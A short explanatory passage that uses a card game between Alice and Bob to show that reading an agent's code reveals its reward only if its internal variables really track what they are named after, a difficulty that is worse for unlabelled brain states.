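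If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to find out which reward she has. One version of the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. But reading the code only tells us her reward if a variable with a name like "cards" actually tracks the cards. The variables in a human brain aren't labelled, so we would first have to work out what its states represent.
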